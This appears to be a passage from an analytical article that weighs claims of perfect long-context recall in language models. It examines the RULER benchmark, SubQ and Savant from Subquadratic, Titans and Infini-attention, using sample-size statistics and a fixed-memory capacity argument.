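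| Trials without an error | Error rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

No number of trials can establish an error rate of zero. That requires a proof about the system, such as the proof that a hash table has perfect recall because it stores every key and compares it with the query.

A single error in 50 answers raises the upper limit on the true error rate to 9.1% at the same confidence. This limit holds only if the answers are independent. A model can get fifty questions about one text all right or all wrong for the same reason, so the tester should use many different texts.

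### What RULER and similar tests measure

Developers often support long-context claims with *RULER*, which Hsieh and colleagues designed to test more than finding a single needle. Its 13 tasks fall into four categories: needle tests, following a chain of variable assignments, finding the most common words in a list, and answering questions from a document hidden among others. The original experiments used 500 examples per task at each length, up to 128,000 tokens.

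These additions reveal failures that a single-needle test misses. Hsieh and colleagues tested Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed context of 200,000 tokens. When they filled a text of 256,000 tokens with distracting needles, its score dropped by about 40 percentage points. The model often returned a value located near the correct one, which suggests that it had found the right region but couldn't pick out the key. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. In long texts it sometimes returned only part of a UUID.

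*RULER* is still far from a test of perfect recall. In most of its needle tasks, a longer text contains more filler but no more needles. The exception is the version where needles fill the whole haystack. If each needle in that version takes 25 tokens and has a seven-digit value, a text of 128,000 tokens contains about 119,000 bits of values, and a text of 4 million tokens contains about 3.7 million. Both would fit in the 25-million-bit state. A perfect score at 4 million tokens would therefore not prove that a model's memory grows, and a poor score could have causes other than a full memory.

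The scoring is also looser than exact matching. Hsieh and colleagues check whether the correct output is present in the answer, so a model can add wrong values without losing credit. They report one number per length and list the lack of a breakdown by needle position as a limitation. Their measure of "effective" context is looser still, since it is the longest input at which a model's average stays above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens.

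Other criticisms concern usefulness rather than memory. Chroma, a database company, points out that needle tests mostly reward direct word matching, while real questions often use different words from the text. Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* makes the related point that synthetic scores often don't reflect performance on real tasks. Random keys and values are still the right choice for testing perfect recall, because a model can get the answers only from memory.

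### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Impossible as stated | The state is fixed, and the information to be recalled grows without limit |
| True because memory grows | The system keeps the whole input, and it finds any requested item reliably |
| True up to a finite length | The state is fixed, H stays below B up to the stated length, and tests at that length succeed |
| About something easier than recall | The evidence concerns one planted fact, predictable text, or a question known in advance |

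A developer may make several claims about one product, and each claim needs its own verdict. If a claim is possible but untested, the reader should leave it open.

### SubQ: one fact in 12 million tokens

The company Subquadratic builds language models around a method it calls Subquadratic Sparse Attention, or SSA. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) advertised "near-perfect long-context retrieval up to 12M tokens" on the needle test.

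Restated precisely, the claim is modest. According to Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, each text contained one statement with a UUID, surrounded by unrelated prose, and the model had to return the UUID exactly. The company used 50 texts per length. The model succeeded every time at 1 and 2 million tokens and 98% of the time at 6 and 12 million, which is 49 out of 50. (The caption of one chart gives 100% at all four lengths, contradicting the text.)

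The answer contains at most 128 bits, so the fourth verdict applies and the test measures something easier than recall. The result is still an achievement, because the model had trained on texts of at most 2 million tokens, and many models can't find even a single needle in texts longer than those they trained on. But the test doesn't measure how many of the other 12 million tokens the model could have returned.

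There is also some doubt about which model produced the scores at the longest context lengths. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, describe an evaluation that Subquadratic commissioned from the data company Appen. They attribute the scores at 6 and 12 million tokens to a "nano variant" of the model. Ramirez and colleagues don't mention a variant and attribute all four scores to SubQ-1.1-Small.

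A model can pass every single-needle test and still fail when there are distracting needles. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports Appen's earlier test of the version Subquadratic released in May, using *RULER* at about 131,000 tokens with 100 samples per task. The model scored 100% on all three single-needle tasks, but 96%, 83% and 68% on the three tasks with distracting needles. The overall average of 95.6% doesn't show that the model failed about a third of the time on the task closest to associative recall. Ramirez and colleagues report 99.12% for the June model, which still leaves room for failures, though much smaller ones.

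### Savant: does the memory grow?

In December 2026 Subquadratic released Savant, which accepts up to 4 million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a *RULER* score of 92.6% at that length and describes the model's compute per token as "always the same". These statements don't amount to a claim that Savant escapes the memory limit, because Subquadratic doesn't claim perfect recall or unbounded context, and constant compute per token doesn't imply constant memory.

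It is harder to establish whether Savant keeps its full KV cache. Ramirez and colleagues report that SSA's memory use grows linearly with the length of the text. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) explains that for each query the model selects positions from anywhere in the text by their content and computes exact attention over them. A model can do this only if it still has keys and values for every position it might select, or can rebuild them. According to the product page, agents can also return to original information instead of summarising or discarding it, although this could refer to the stored text rather than the cache.

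All of this suggests a full cache, but Subquadratic does not say so outright in these documents or state how many bytes each token adds. Appen's published summaries give time and operation counts at several lengths but no memory figures.

Other developers have been more open about comparable designs. LMSYS (2026), a group that works on software for running language models, describes a hybrid in which 12 of 48 layers store keys and values for every token and the other 36 have a fixed state. An index selects at most 2,051 positions for each query, but the cache keeps all the original keys and values. Readers can tell from this description that memory and the work of scanning the index both grow with the context.

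Subquadratic has published even less about how SSA selects its positions. Ramirez and colleagues state that selection, retrieval and attention each take linear time in total, but they put the mechanism outside the scope of their report. They report that at 12 million tokens the model attended to 0.13% of token pairs, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 positions per token, depending on whether the count includes only earlier tokens. That is about 770 times fewer than full attention, somewhat short of the "nearly 1,000x" in the company's summary.

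Most sparse designs aren't claimed to run in linear time. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that in a model like DeepSeek V3.2, whose indexer compares every query with every key, the indexer takes 190 times as much computation at 12 million tokens as the attention it selects keys for. The tree designed by Lufkin and colleagues avoids this full scan, but its total computation still grows faster than the length of the text. If SSA does constant work per token, it can't compare each query with every stored key, so it must narrow the search in some other way. Unless the query contains an exact key, that search may miss the right entry.

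The timing results are consistent with the claim. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh found that SSA took 7.95 times as long to process eight times as many tokens, in tests where Appen had access to the algorithm's code. For the complete Savant model, Subquadratic reports 10.28 seconds to the first word of an answer with 1 million tokens and 45.00 seconds with 4 million. The time per token is close to constant over this range, rising 9% from 10.3 to 11.3 microseconds.

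Even without the proof, the *RULER* score rules out perfect recall. An average of 92.6% over 13 tasks could mean that the model is slightly unreliable at everything, or that it is perfect at 12 tasks and scores 3.8% on the last one. Some of the missing points probably come from the word-counting tasks, which require more than recall and where Ramirez and colleagues found most of SubQ's remaining errors. One of the question-answering tasks may also repeat its distractor paragraphs at this length.

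There is little independent evidence on Savant. Dotson (2026) interviewed the company's chief executive, Alex Whedon, for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, but the article doesn't include a separate test of recall. Whedon said the company began with 4 million tokens, rather than the 12 million it had offered in May, to give customers time to adjust.

Savant is therefore most likely a growing-memory model whose retrieval takes little compute but is imperfect. The proof does not rule out perfect recall for such a model, but the published scores show that Savant has not achieved it. To settle whether its memory grows, Subquadratic would need to publish the size of the saved state at, say, 1, 2 and 4 million tokens.

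### Titans: a fixed memory and a window of 2 million tokens

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention over a limited window with a small network that updates its weights as it reads. The paper reports that the design scales to more than 2 million tokens, with higher accuracy on needle-in-a-haystack tests than the models it was compared with.

Neither the window nor the number of changing weights grows, so Titans has a fixed state. Behrouz and colleagues describe the memory as limited, include a decay mechanism to manage it, and criticise earlier linear models for compressing very long texts into small states. They did not claim perfect recall over unlimited input, and anyone who cites Titans as an example of it is making a claim that is impossible as stated.

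The proof alone can't establish whether a Titans model could have perfect recall at 2 million tokens. Two million random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contain about 30 million bits, which would fit in 1.9 million 16-bit numbers. A Titans model with that many changing weights would have enough room, so a critic needs to know the size of the memory before calling perfect recall at this length impossible. A supporter needs evidence that the model can use the room. The paper's table of needle results stops at 16,000 tokens, and recalling a single needle requires very little memory at any length. Higher accuracy than other models isn't enough evidence either, because a model can outperform them while still forgetting a great deal.

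A later attempt to rebuild the design did not test its long-context claim. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, found no official code and had to guess several details, including the number of layers and attention heads. Because their hardware was limited, they split their inputs into short chunks, usually of 32 to 128 tokens, and varied the total length from 128 to 512 tokens. The longest input was about 1/4,000 the length of a 2-million-token input.

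Within that range, the memory helped. In a test of film recommendations, it raised the ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, close to an established model's 0.45. In a test of predicting missing words in news articles, accuracy was 5.5% with the memory and 5.2% without it. But when Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the network and let only the memory change, performance barely changed. They suggest that the frozen layers no longer produced keys and values that suited the changing memory. These results suggest that the memory carries some information between chunks, but they don't test long-range recall.

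### Infini-attention: unlimited input, limited memory

Researchers at Google introduced Infini-attention in 2024 with a broader claim, that it lets transformers handle infinitely long inputs with bounded memory and computation. The model processes text in segments, using ordinary attention within each segment and carrying older information forward in a fixed-size linear-attention matrix.

The promise is true of processing, since the model can keep reading forever without running out of memory. It could not be true of perfect recall, because the matrix has a fixed number of bits. The best-known result was retrieving a passkey from a text of 1 million tokens. A passkey is a single short fact, so this again tests something easier than perfect recall.

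Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried to reproduce the method later that year and reported that they had failed. The more times their models compressed the memory, the worse they retrieved information. Crosstalk would produce this pattern, but so would poor training, and the memory limit can't explain losing one short fact. The failed reproduction is a good reason to doubt that the method works reliably in practice, but the case against perfect recall over infinite input doesn't depend on that result.

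### Errors that sceptics make

A fixed state can store a text exactly if the text contains no more information than the state can hold. DeltaNet's 99.8% accuracy in copying passages of 4,096 tokens shows that a trained model can come close to this. When a recurrent model fails at a length far below its ceiling, the cause must therefore be its design or its training. The most common mistake is to treat the ceiling as a prediction of how much a model will recall in practice. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, argue that recurrent models are weak at retrieval because a state that compresses the past cannot also preserve it word for word, but this is true only above the ceiling.

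A sceptic who predicts failure at a particular length therefore needs evidence about that kind of model. The measured capacity of one pair per 32 to 36 numbers is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it comes from particular designs and training methods, and a better design could exceed it. The sceptic should acknowledge this and present the forecast as less certain than the proof.

A linear-time model doesn't have to forget if its memory grows with the context. The hash table is one example, and Zhou, whose theorem sceptics might cite to argue otherwise, accepts that constant computation per token is compatible with full recall if memory grows. SSA's linear running time therefore doesn't make it impossible. The time bounds on attention don't show that it's impossible either, since most of them rest on unproved conjectures.

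Small samples can also mislead critics. The drop in SubQ's score from 100% at 2 million tokens to 98% at 6 million is weak evidence of forgetting, because it reflects a single error in 50 trials. A model with a constant error rate of 1% would make at least one error in 50 trials about 39% of the time. A tester would need a few thousand trials at each length to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%.
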